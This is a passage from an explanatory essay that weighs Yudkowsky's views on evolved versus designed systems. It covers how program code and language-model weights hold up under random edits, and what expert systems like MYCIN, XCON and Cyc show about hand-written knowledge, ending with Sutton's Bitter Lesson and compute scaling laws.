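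robustness = (edited versions that compile and pass every test) / (all edited versions)

The average was 36.8 per cent, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

An edited version might pass only because the tests are poor. The researchers therefore edited only code that the tests run, and counted versions with identical machine instructions as one. On average, 26.7 per cent of edited versions passed for the four sorting routines, whose tests run every instruction. The average was 29.8 per cent for four programs with more than a thousand tests each, and 43.7 per cent for the real-world programs, whose tests were much patchier. Poor tests probably inflate the overall average but cannot account for all of it. The researchers also examined by hand 35 harmless edits to the bubble sort routine, and all 35 versions still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they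 printed, and ten changed internal values that made no difference to the result.

Programs are less fragile than Yudkowsky supposed, though 63 per cent of the edits broke something. The edits were also fairly mild, because they moved whole, valid statements. Changing random characters would more often produce text that does not compile.

Smoothness depends on how bad each failure is, which a pass-or-fail test does not measure. For bubble sort, a looser test gives some indication. When the researchers required only that an edited version compile and run without crashing, 84.8 per cent passed, so most of the broken versions ran to the end and printed the wrong output. This contradicts the claim that a small change usually causes a crash. It does not show that the program is smooth, because a list in the wrong order may be as useless as no list.

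Schulte and colleagues quote an estimate that about 16 per cent of mutations in fruit flies, and 30 per cent in humans and their close relatives, have effectively no influence on fitness. Programs seem to tolerate at least as large a share of mutations, but the comparison is loose because selection in a large population of flies removes mutations whose harm is far too slight for a software test to detect.

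So many edits may do no harm because any task has many correct programs. For example, one common sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part, and either part can be sorted first. Schulte and colleagues suggest a more complicated explanation, that decades of use and modification by programmers may have favoured robust code. This would give programs some of the history that Yudkowsky said they lack, but it doesn't explain as well why short sorting routines also tolerate edits.

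Another of their experiments bears directly on Yudkowsky's reason. The researchers started with a routine called insertion sort, for which 26 per cent of random edits to the machine instructions were harmless. If edits acted independently, ten in a row would leave the routine working about once in 700,000 attempts. By testing after every edit and keeping only the versions that passed, the researchers obtained 100 working versions, each 250 edits away from the original.

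The share of further edits that did no harm rose as the program accumulated random changes. Some of the rise came from useless extra instructions, which can be edited safely, but a small increase remained when the researchers rejected every version longer than the original. Surviving random changes therefore made this code more tolerant of further edits on an ordinary computer. The experiment used a single short program, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

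Tolerance of random edits can be useful. In one experiment, researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each without using the tests that would reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the bug.

A later study of Java programs, *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), confirmed that programs tolerate many edits and examined which regions of code tolerate them best. It also discusses research showing that some programs still produce correct results after being disturbed while running.

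### One parameter among billions

Yudkowsky expected neural networks, including artificial ones, to be smoother than hand-written code. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion parameters to zero can ruin the network. Llama-7B is a language model, a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

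| Change to Llama-7B | Average score on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest parameters set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in one of the first layers. It multiplies a number that is already large, and direct links between layers carry the huge result through the rest of the network. One effect is to lower the probability of common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 per cent. When the researchers put the huge result back by hand, the model recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so they have explained only part of the mechanism.

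Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five of them they removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity, for example, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In the other five they removed the parameters with the largest values, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the effect of removing super weights is not universal. But Yu and colleagues identified super weights by the abnormal signals they produce, and noted that a super weight need not be the largest parameter. The second group of models may therefore contain super weights that Subramanian and colleagues did not find.

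Some models that divide their layers into thousands of small networks, called experts, have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive and uninformative text.

Trained networks can therefore have single points of failure as severe as any in hand-written code, but random damage seldom hits one. A random parameter in Llama-7B has about a one in seven billion chance of being the super weight, whereas most random edits to the programs that Schulte and colleagues tested broke something. Yudkowsky's contrast holds up well as a claim about random changes to parameters.

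The contrast is weaker in Bennett's own example, flipping a random bit. Many networks now store each parameter in 16 bits, eight of which set its scale. Flipping the first of those eight multiplies a typical parameter by 2¹²⁸, enough to swamp every other number in the sum it enters. A random flip has a one in sixteen chance of hitting that bit. The fragility comes from the number format, which engineers designed, and this fits Bennett's point that learning operates only on the top layers of a computer.

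### Between selection and design

Gradient descent, the training procedure from the butterfly example, works without a plan, as selection does. Each step depends only on what would reduce the loss now, so training never builds a part in advance for the network to use later.

It also shares selection's difficulty with parts that are useless alone. Suppose that a network's output is the product of two parameters, *a* and *b*, that the right output is 1, and that the loss is

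*L* = (1 − *ab*)²

The slope with respect to *a* is −2*b*(1 − *ab*). If both parameters are zero, both slopes are zero, and training never starts. If both are 0.1, each slope is −0.198, and a step with η = 0.5 raises both to 0.199. The product goes from 0.01 to about 0.04. Each part, like the first light-sensitive nerve ending, must already be slightly useful before it can improve. This is one reason engineers start networks from random parameters rather than zeros.

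Unlike selection, gradient descent changed both parameters in the same step, each in the right direction. Changing *a* alone would have raised the product only to 0.02. In a network with seven billion parameters, one calculation gives all seven billion slopes and takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. Testing each parameter separately would take seven billion runs.

Mutation has no such guidance, so in a space of *n* parameters a small random step typically makes only about 1/√*n* as much progress as a step of the same length along the slope. For seven billion parameters, that is about 1/84,000. Half of all random steps make things worse. A population can partly compensate, because selection favours many separate improvements at once and sexual reproduction combines them.

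Gradient descent usually trains a single network, so one part can rely on another that has not first become common in a population. Every parameter also passes directly to the next step, without being compressed into a genome. Conclusions about evolution that depend on populations or genomes, such as the argument for universal adaptations, therefore do not carry over to trained networks. Conclusions that depend only on small steps without foresight are more likely to carry over.

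Random search works much better on a network that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the parameters of language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion of them. They measured the share of random changes *ε* that raised a model's score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[ *s*(θ + *ε*) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m* ]

The share of helpful changes to the trained parameters grew with the size of the model. Most of these changes improved one task at the expense of others.

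Gan and Isola then generated thousands of randomly changed versions of the network, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat both gradient-based methods and an evolutionary one, although answering a question took 50 times as much computation. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. They describe an untrained network as a haystack with very few needles, so gradient descent or another structured search has to do most of the training first.

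Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left a model's parameters unchanged and added random amounts to its output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as, or better than, randomly changing the parameters. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Their result weakens the idea that nearby parameter settings include useful specialists. But a large trained network can still work after a small random change to every parameter, as a smooth design should.

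A trained language model's parameters depend on one another. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest parameters of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 61 per cent to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same type of layer instead raised accuracy to 64 per cent, and a method that coordinated changes across whole layers reached about 67 per cent.

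### What a designer can do better

The fragility of hand-written code can be useful. Yudkowsky lists several things that computers do better than nerve cells, including copying data without loss, calculating to very high precision, and running hundreds of millions of steps in sequence. In many tasks a nearly correct result is worthless. A bank, for example, needs the exact account number. When a program crashes at a faulty step, the programmer at least knows where to look.

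Designers can also reuse parts. The investor Steve Jurvetson argued in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) that engineers can move a component to a new setting because they understand how it works and where it connects to the rest. An evolved system may have no boundaries between components, and finding any takes serious reverse-engineering. He conceded that designed systems break easily and had so far solved only simple problems.

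Understanding a program's parts also makes it possible to prove that the program works. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each into its place among those it has already sorted. The first item alone is already in order. If the first *k* items are in order, inserting the next one correctly leaves *k* + 1 in order, so the whole list ends up sorted. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. The proof covers all of them, and lists of every other length, whereas Schulte and colleagues had only ten tests for their sorting routines.

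The computer scientist Danny Hillis used simulated evolution to produce a program that sorted numbers well. Jurvetson says that the code was very hard to understand, and that working out how it sorted would have revealed little about other evolved programs.

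## Special-purpose code for a high-level ability, and why it is called a flaw

Special-purpose code is written by a programmer to handle one task, or one kind of case, directly. Hand-written code suits sorting because a programmer can state exactly what a sorted list is, but nobody can state as exactly what a butterfly looks like, or how to get one out of a room without hurting it. In a person, the abilities to recognize a butterfly and to get it out safely come from many simpler processes working together, and Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had gone wrong by writing code for the end result.

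### Skipped levels and hardwired knowledge

Yudkowsky's charge covers two errors. The worse, in his view, is implementing a high-level process without the layers that produce it in a mind, which he calls collapsing the levels of organisation. A level of organisation is a layer of a system whose parts are built from the layer beneath. He counts eight in the human body: atoms, molecules, proteins, cells, tissues, organs, organ systems and the whole body. A program in which BUTTERFLY is only a symbol linked to INSECT and FLOWER leaves out everything beneath the concept in a person, including sight and memories of particular butterflies.

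The other error is hardwiring what a system should learn. A programmer who builds an excellent artificial eye still makes this error if she writes the butterfly pattern by hand.

Yudkowsky found hardwiring and skipped levels together so often that he had trouble telling their effects apart, but they can occur separately. A program that reads articles and adds links between bare symbols skips levels without being hardwired, since it learns the links but has nothing beneath the symbols. A hand-drawn outline that a program compares with the edges in a photograph is hardwired, because a person supplied the content, but it rests on a lower level. Yudkowsky blames skipped levels, rather than hardwiring, for the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol inside a program could come to mean anything.

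### The five levels

A light bulb can illustrate the five levels of his theory.

| Level | Example in a person | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Nerve cells and their connections | Genes, or a programmer |
| Sensory modalities | Seeing the shape and shine of the glass | Genes and normal surroundings, or a programmer |
| Concepts | "Light bulb" | Experience, kept in long-term memory |
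| Thoughts | "That bulb is broken" | Concepts put together for the moment |
| Deliberation | Working out how to clear up the glass | Sequences of thoughts |

Some parts of the mind don't fit neatly into Yudkowsky's five levels. The hippocampus, which helps to form memories, is not a sense, but he puts it on the same level as the senses because it is a distinct piece of inherited machinery. He also warns that having five levels is not enough to make a system intelligent. It needs the right senses, concepts and thoughts, and the higher levels do not emerge automatically once the lowest one is in place.

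He asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb, to show how much a concept depends on what lies beneath it. He saw a glass pyramid with a bulb on its base. His mind had apparently picked out a triangle's shape rather than its colour or line thickness, and had resolved the conflict between a flat figure and a solid object by choosing a pyramid. Then he noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges, and the edges in the picture became rounded. He thought all this took less than a second. He offers it as an illustration rather than evidence, because people are poor observers of their own thinking.

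A program that uses bare symbols can perform the same combination in one step, by changing the SHAPE entry in its LIGHT-BULB record from PEAR to TRIANGLE. The result is a valid record, but the program has no basis for choosing a pyramid over a flat triangle, and it will not round the edges unless somebody has written rules about corners, glass and skin.

### A table of sums

Yudkowsky's main argument for the lower levels is an analogy with arithmetic. Computers usually store whole numbers as rows of binary digits, or bits. With 32 bits there are 2³² possible numbers, or about 4.3 billion. He imagines researchers who don't know how a computer adds such numbers, and who try to build an expert system for addition by entering facts. They enter that two and two make four, that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven, and so on. A complete table needs an entry for every pair of numbers:

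2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

Someone who entered one fact a second would take about 585 billion years to finish. Leaving out duplicates, such as twenty-one and sixteen when sixteen and twenty-one has already been entered, would only halve the work.

A real adding circuit works on the bits instead. It goes from right to left, as children do on paper. In each column it takes one bit from each number, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column before. It produces a bit of the answer, *s*, and a new carry, *c*′:

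*s* = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

*c*′ = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* XOR *b*))

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, AND gives 1 if both are, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. Both formulas use *a* XOR *b*, which can be computed once and shared, so each column needs five operations. A logic gate, a simple electronic part, performs one operation, so 32 columns need 160 gates.

In binary, twenty-one is 010101 and sixteen is 010000. Only the fifth column from the right contains two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries 1 into the sixth. The sum is 100101, or thirty-seven. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers doubles the circuit to 320 gates but squares the size of the table, to 2¹²⁸ entries.

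Yudkowsky thinks the imaginary researchers would run into problems familiar to AI researchers. They would organise internet volunteers to enter more sums, and philosophers would debate how the symbol THIRTY-SEVEN gets its meaning. Optimists would say that earlier projects had failed for lack of computing power.

The calculation proves that a full list of what a process does can be far larger than the process itself, but not that common sense rests on a mechanism as compact as an adder. Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy is partly unfair, because it cannot show that AI's real troubles had this cause. He adds that the arithmetic project would be easier to rescue than a typical network of symbols, since even a Martian reading the table could work out from its regularities that it described addition.

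The analogy is also unfair because real expert systems have rules with variables, and one such rule can cover any number of cases. Suppose a program has to know the order of 100 landmarks along a road. Listing every pair takes 4,950 facts. With the rule "if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C", 99 facts are enough. Yudkowsky discusses similar rules and replies that a mind able to picture the road needs none of them, because it can read the answer off the picture. His reply is stronger if the program must also work out whether a lorry parked at one landmark hides another from a driver. That takes new rules, but a picture with the right sizes and positions already contains the answer.

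Selection can also produce lists of special cases. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an earlier book-length work on designing an AI with benevolent goals, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a creature that benefits from turning every number it meets into 67. It has evolved a reflex that adds 4 to 63, another that adds 5 to 62, and so on. It has no proper reflex for 61, so it adds 8 and gets 69. If 68 becomes the best number, every reflex has to evolve again separately, whereas a general ability to subtract would need only one change.

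The adding circuit is also special-purpose, and people designed it. The analogy is therefore an argument for writing code at the right level, not for letting a machine learn. Yudkowsky made this clearer in a later essay, *Artificial Addition*, in which people enter sums into pocket calculators by hand. He also mocks researchers who hope to evolve an adder without understanding addition. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a friendly reply, concedes that the essay has aged badly now that large language models work. Their engineers never worked out how people understand language, and small networks have even learned working methods of addition from examples. Builders evidently don't have to understand an ability to produce it, though listing sums by hand is still hopeless.

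### What gets lost between a thought and a program

The criticism of special-purpose code is also based on how programmers work. Yudkowsky describes programming as translating thoughts into code. The programmer considers how she would solve a problem and writes her method as steps a computer can carry out. But people observe only the highest level of their own minds. Someone can remember a birthday party but can't observe how the hippocampus stored the memory. The code therefore matches the content of the programmer's thoughts but omits the processes that produced them.

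This argument is convincing for abilities that people can't explain, such as recognising a face, but weak for long division, because a person doing long division is already following written instructions.

Yudkowsky then argues that hand-made content lacks richness. A child who has learned what a butterfly is can do more than recognise one. She remembers particular butterflies, connects them with other things that flutter, and can imagine a blue one even if she has only seen white ones. Yudkowsky expects that a programmer who tried to write all this down would lose patience or produce something fragile. His claim is about the limits of human labour, so it does not show that the task is impossible.

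Opacity, a separate problem, means that the system's own processes cannot inspect or modify what its programmers put in. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2001. One thermostat turns the heating on at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the air conditioning on at 74. It keeps the room at about 73, but the number 73 may appear nowhere in its program. Another thermostat looks up a target temperature, which happens to be 73, and a person or another program can easily change it. Its method of keeping the room at the target is still opaque, however. The program might not be able to predict that the heating will come on, or even represent that the heating exists.

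The last defect, isolation, is that inserted knowledge isn't connected to what the system would have learned while acquiring that knowledge itself. By the time a child knows that glass breaks, she has usually learned that dropped things fall and that some edges cut. A program that receives BREAKS(GLASS) from its programmer has learned neither. The programmer can insert related facts too, but Yudkowsky thinks that guessing which facts are related is a poor substitute for having learned them.

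He concludes that such a system will fail on cases nobody foresaw. This also assumes that unforeseen cases are common in the task, as they are in conversation, but they are rare in payroll. Opacity and isolation also matter mainly in a machine that is supposed to keep learning, and a payroll program can do its job without examining its own rules.

When programmers face too many special cases, the standard approach is to find the general problem behind them and solve that once. Yudkowsky admires this habit but thinks it misleads people who want to build a general intelligence. Each general solution still comes from a programmer thinking about some class of problems. A general intelligence would have to do that thinking itself, and he sees no reason to expect that writing ever broader solutions will eventually produce a machine that can.

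He did allow for some hand-made concepts at the start, in case a system needs a few before it can form its own. The programmers should make these concepts with the same tools the system will use, so that it can modify them, and the system should replace them as early as possible.

### McDermott's renaming test

Researchers had warned each other about bare symbols long before. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and blamed this partly on the field's own habits. He made fun of three of them and, according to Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, admitted to all three himself.

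One habit was to give parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who calls his program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott, quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), advises him to call it G0034 instead and then see whether he can persuade anyone that G0034 does any understanding.

The same test works on stored knowledge. A program of the time might use IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) to record that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming one symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked much more dubious. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky goes further and replaces all the suggestive English names.

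Renaming never changes what a program does. A payroll program with random variable names still pays everyone the right amount, so failing to look impressive after the change is not in itself a fault. The test removes the meaning that a human reader had supplied. The payroll program is just as useful without that meaning, because its output is money in bank accounts, but a network of symbols that only produces more symbols depends on it much more.

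Whether a renamed symbol can be identified depends on how much structure surrounds it. Yudkowsky claimed in 2002 that after a complete renaming nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". In 2017, however, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and their colleagues took separate collections of English and Spanish text and represented each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, based on the words that appear near it. They then rotated one set of points until it fitted the other. Without a dictionary or any translated sentences, the method found a correct Spanish word for about four out of five English test words. A pattern of relations can therefore identify a symbol, provided the pattern is far denser than the few links a programmer writes by hand.

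This does not answer a deeper objection from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Yudkowsky cites. Harnad compared a network of bare symbols to a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary from which a person must learn Chinese as a first language. Someone who already speaks English might decode the dictionary by looking for familiar patterns, much as the 2017 method did, but Harnad asked how anyone could learn from it without already knowing a language.

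According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has applied McDermott's warning to language models whose makers describe the text the models produce before an answer as "reasoning". The test is harder to apply to a trained network because nobody named its important parts. The risk lies instead in the words researchers later choose to describe what they find.

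### Expert systems at work

If this criticism is right, a large collection of hand-written rules should do well on the cases its programmers had in mind, do badly on others, and need constant additions. Two well-known expert systems partly fit this prediction.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for choosing antibiotics. In an evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists judged the prescriptions that MYCIN and five Stanford faculty members gave for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing which were the program's. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for the faculty members. A few hundred rules were enough to match experts on this narrow medical task, although hospitals never adopted the program for routine use.

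In 1984, the computer scientist John McCarthy described how MYCIN failed outside that task. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without other treatment the patient would die long before the course ended. MYCIN's rules connected bacteria with drugs but did not represent what happens to a patient during treatment.

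From 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to check customers' orders for computers and work out how the parts should fit together. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. XCON started with fewer than a thousand rules and had more than 10,000 by the end of the decade. Accounts by people who worked on it suggest that about 40 to 50 per cent of the rules changed every year. At 10,000 rules, that is at least 4,000 changes a year, or about 16 every working day. Each change could also affect how other rules behaved, and 10,000 rules form almost 50 million pairs that might interact.

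Some of this upkeep doesn't count against hand-written rules, because Digital kept releasing new products and a trained network would have needed new data just as often. XCON's rules also dealt with cables, cabinets and circuit boards that the company had designed itself and whose properties its engineers could look up. XCON shows that special-purpose code can be worthwhile for a demanding expert task when people can list the relevant facts and the owner is willing to keep paying for upkeep.

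MYCIN's failure in McCarthy's example has two possible explanations. Yudkowsky's is that the program had no levels beneath its symbols. The other is that it lacked what every adult knows about illness, time and death, and that someone should add this knowledge. Douglas Lenat spent nearly forty years testing the second explanation.

### Lenat's case for Cyc

Lenat chose hand-written knowledge partly because he thought his programs AM and Eurisko had stopped making progress for lack of starting knowledge. Learning from scratch also looked like a dead end. *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes an account of the period according to which most researchers had decided by the 1970s that machine learning was hopelessly difficult. That was a reasonable belief given the computers and data of the time.

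In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in logic that a computer could use. He expected to write only part of it. Once Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading, and eventually by planning its own experiments. Cyc was therefore meant as a starting stock of concepts. Yudkowsky also allowed for such a stock, though he would have wanted the concepts to be built on senses.

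Lenat (1995) gives examples of the statements the project's staff wrote: a person has to be awake to eat; people can usually see each other's noses, but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He thought a machine would need about a million more. No encyclopedia contains such statements, because every reader already knows them. That was a strong argument for writing them by hand, since a program can hardly learn from books what nobody publishes.

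These statements are far more general than entries in a table of sums. The one about peanut butter reflects a distinction between substances and objects that applies to thousands of things. But each statement has exceptions. A patient in a coma can receive food through a tube. A rope is an object, like a table, yet cutting it in half gives two ropes. Cyc's logic allowed for exceptions, but somebody had to think of them, whereas most people can work out the rope case by picturing the cut, even if they have never considered it before.

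Cyc also grouped its assertions into contexts called microtheories, so that "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" could each be true in its own context. Yudkowsky warned against mistaking a microtheory of vision, which contains statements about seeing, for a sense of sight, which takes in light and extracts edges, shading and motion from it.

Some of his other criticisms fit Cyc less well. Its assertions were data that the program could search, combine and in principle revise, which makes them more like the thermostat's stored target than its buried method. Cyc was less opaque than most software, and a person could trace its conclusions back to the assertions behind them.

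### Thirty million assertions

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Cyc had about a million assertions by 1994. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at roughly 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is about $7 per assertion and about 60 assertions per person per working day.

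The labour spent on Cyc almost exactly matched Lenat's higher estimate and was two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years that Turing had allowed for writing an adult mind. The number of statements was at least 60 times what Lenat had expected, although his estimate was for rules and the later figure includes simpler assertions. Cyc never reached the point where it would start to learn most things for itself. Liu reports that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough.

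Lenat's company, Cycorp, supported itself for decades, largely by building custom systems for clients. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for wider use. Cyc could represent that a dropped apple falls and that an apple is smaller than a person.

That same month, a neural network called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) describes how far the field had moved away from Lenat by then. It quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

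In *Cyc*, the abstract of the same essay, Liu agrees that the project failed and adds that Cycorp's secrecy and isolation made matters worse. Liu writes that there is no evidence that Cyc has any general intelligence. This lack of evidence is less telling because outsiders had few chances to test the system, but a company with a machine that could learn by reading would have had strong reason to show it.

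The psychologist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he grants that nobody will use Cyc as a replacement for a language model, but he argues that machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it, and that the systems of 2023 lacked it. Language models have become much more capable since, so his judgement about what they lack may no longer hold. His point about Lenat's goal does not depend on that judgement, because the goal can be good even if the method failed.

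Cyc's failure is strong evidence against the idea that writing down enough common sense will trigger learning, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation. Cyc skipped the lower levels and also hardwired knowledge that people learn, so we can't tell which of the two caused the failure. Slow inference or Cycorp's isolation may also have contributed.

Language models help to separate the two. The early successful ones learned only from text, without sight or hearing, and the pieces of words they received had no more built-in meaning than a Lisp symbol. They could still answer many of the questions that Lenat's staff had tried to cover by hand. By Yudkowsky's account, the lack of senses should have crippled them, since he regarded intelligence without senses as an approach that had been tried and had failed. Lenat was right that people rarely state the obvious, but so much of what they write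 relies on it that a network could recover a good deal of it.

Training gave language models layers of structure above the bare symbols, so they are not just larger semantic networks. Even so, the comparison suggests that Yudkowsky overestimated the harm of leaving out the senses and underestimated the harm of hardwiring what a system could learn, and so ranked the two errors in the wrong order.

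### Where special-purpose code belongs

Yudkowsky accepted hand-written code for the senses, as well as for the ordinary work of programming. Early vision has well-defined stages, and individual nerve cells in the brain sometimes have a clear role in them. Early vision also deals with things that stay the same from one scene to the next.

A simple way to find an edge, for example, is to subtract each brightness value from the next one. If a row of points in a photograph has the values 10, 10, 10, 200 and 200, the differences are 0, 0, 190 and 0, and the large one marks the edge. The method works for both butterflies and lorries because it contains nothing specific to either. But it marks the border of a shadow in the same way as the border of an object. Deciding which edges matter is harder, and closer to the kind of knowledge that Yudkowsky wanted a system to learn. He also left more for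 programmers to write by hand than later practice has, since today's networks usually learn their edge detectors too.

Special-purpose code is the right choice when people can specify every correct answer in advance, as they can for a calculator. They can also do this for a compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions for a particular chip. A compiler has to handle programs that nobody has written yet, but people defined the language, and its rules determine what each of those programs should do.

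Writing such code correctly is still difficult. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. One compiler, CompCert, came with a mathematical proof of correctness for most of its stages, and the researchers found no wrong translations in those stages. Nobody can give such a proof for butterfly recognition, because there is no exact statement of what the program would have to get right.

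Whether special-purpose code is a flaw also depends on the program's purpose. Yudkowsky objects to code that stands in for a mind's own ability to solve problems. Deep Blue's builders wanted a computer that could win at chess, so its inability to do anything else is not a flaw in their work.

Many practical tasks contain both kinds of problem. Income tax software can apply the rates and thresholds exactly because a legislature has written them down. If the law lets people deduct the cost of a room used only for work, the software can also calculate the deduction. But it can't use a table of rates to decide whether a room with a desk, a piano and a guest bed qualifies, and most tax software asks the user to tick a box.

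## Which designs improve as computation grows

Income tax software gives the same answers sooner on a computer a thousand times faster, because the extra speed doesn't improve its hand-written rules. A program that learns or searches can use that speed to train on more examples or try more possibilities, which can improve its answers. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), thinks this difference has decided most of the big contests in the history of AI.

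Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general-purpose methods have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He mainly means learning and search (generating possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and testing them). He calls the lesson bitter because the researchers who lost had put their own understanding into their programs and found doing so satisfying.

Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper and that learning and search turn it into performance, while hand-written knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds the system back. He presents this as a historical pattern, so his argument depends heavily on his examples.

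Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. According to Sutton, some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract, while others used statistics and far more computation, and the statistical methods won. Harpy, the program that met the competition's goals in 1976, only partly fits this account. It searched a large network of possible sound sequences, but people had written the pronunciations and grammar behind that network, so its success is better evidence for search than for doing without human knowledge. Later developments support Sutton more clearly, since learned systems took over speech recognition almost completely.

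### Cheaper chips and human hours

Sutton starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it to the price of computation. If that price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. The gain is much smaller over a three-year research project, so building human knowledge into a program looks like the best way to improve it.

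The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Moore's law was slowing down. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. If it doubled only every twenty years, computation would grow by just 41 per cent in ten. Faster chips also needed more power. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

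The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had still grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the lower rate comes to about a millionfold in ten years. Epoch also found that graphics processors, the chips most networks run on, doubled their performance per dollar about every two and a half years, which is only a factor of 16 in ten years. Most of the growth therefore came from bigger budgets, helped by longer training runs and chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic. Brooks had warned that this would put the work beyond the means of universities, and for the largest models it did. Budgets can't keep multiplying at this rate, so Sutton's first step is less reliable as a forecast than as a description of the past.

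Hand-written knowledge does not grow with computing power. A faster computer would not have helped Lenat's staff think of exceptions to Cyc's assertions. Writing rules twice as fast takes twice the staff, and the new rules also have to work with the old ones. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interact.

This limit would disappear if machines could write the knowledge. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that once AI systems can do AI research, the supply of researchers will grow as fast as computation, and careful handmade solutions might make sense again. Sutton doubted that the case was coherent, since anyone with such machines would already have reached the goal. He also pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge.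 But he called his lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70. Patel's objection seems right within its limited scope, because the second step concerns the cost of human labour and doesn't cover knowledge that a machine writes.

### What ten times the computation buys

Search needs a lot of computation to improve performance. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35. A good method skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, which at best reduces the factor to about 6. Even then, ten times the computation extends the search by only about 1.3 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

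For learning, the best evidence is a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's loss to the resources that went into training it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss *L* fell smoothly as the computation *C* rose:

*L* ∝ *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times the computation therefore leaves

10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89

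or about 89 per cent of the loss. The loss here is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If the loss was 2.0, it falls to 1.78. That corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right piece from 13.5 to 16.8 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

The returns are small but dependable, which is unusual in AI research. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, within a wide range, details such as the number of layers made little difference if the total number of parameters stayed the same. Both results are consistent with Sutton's argument.

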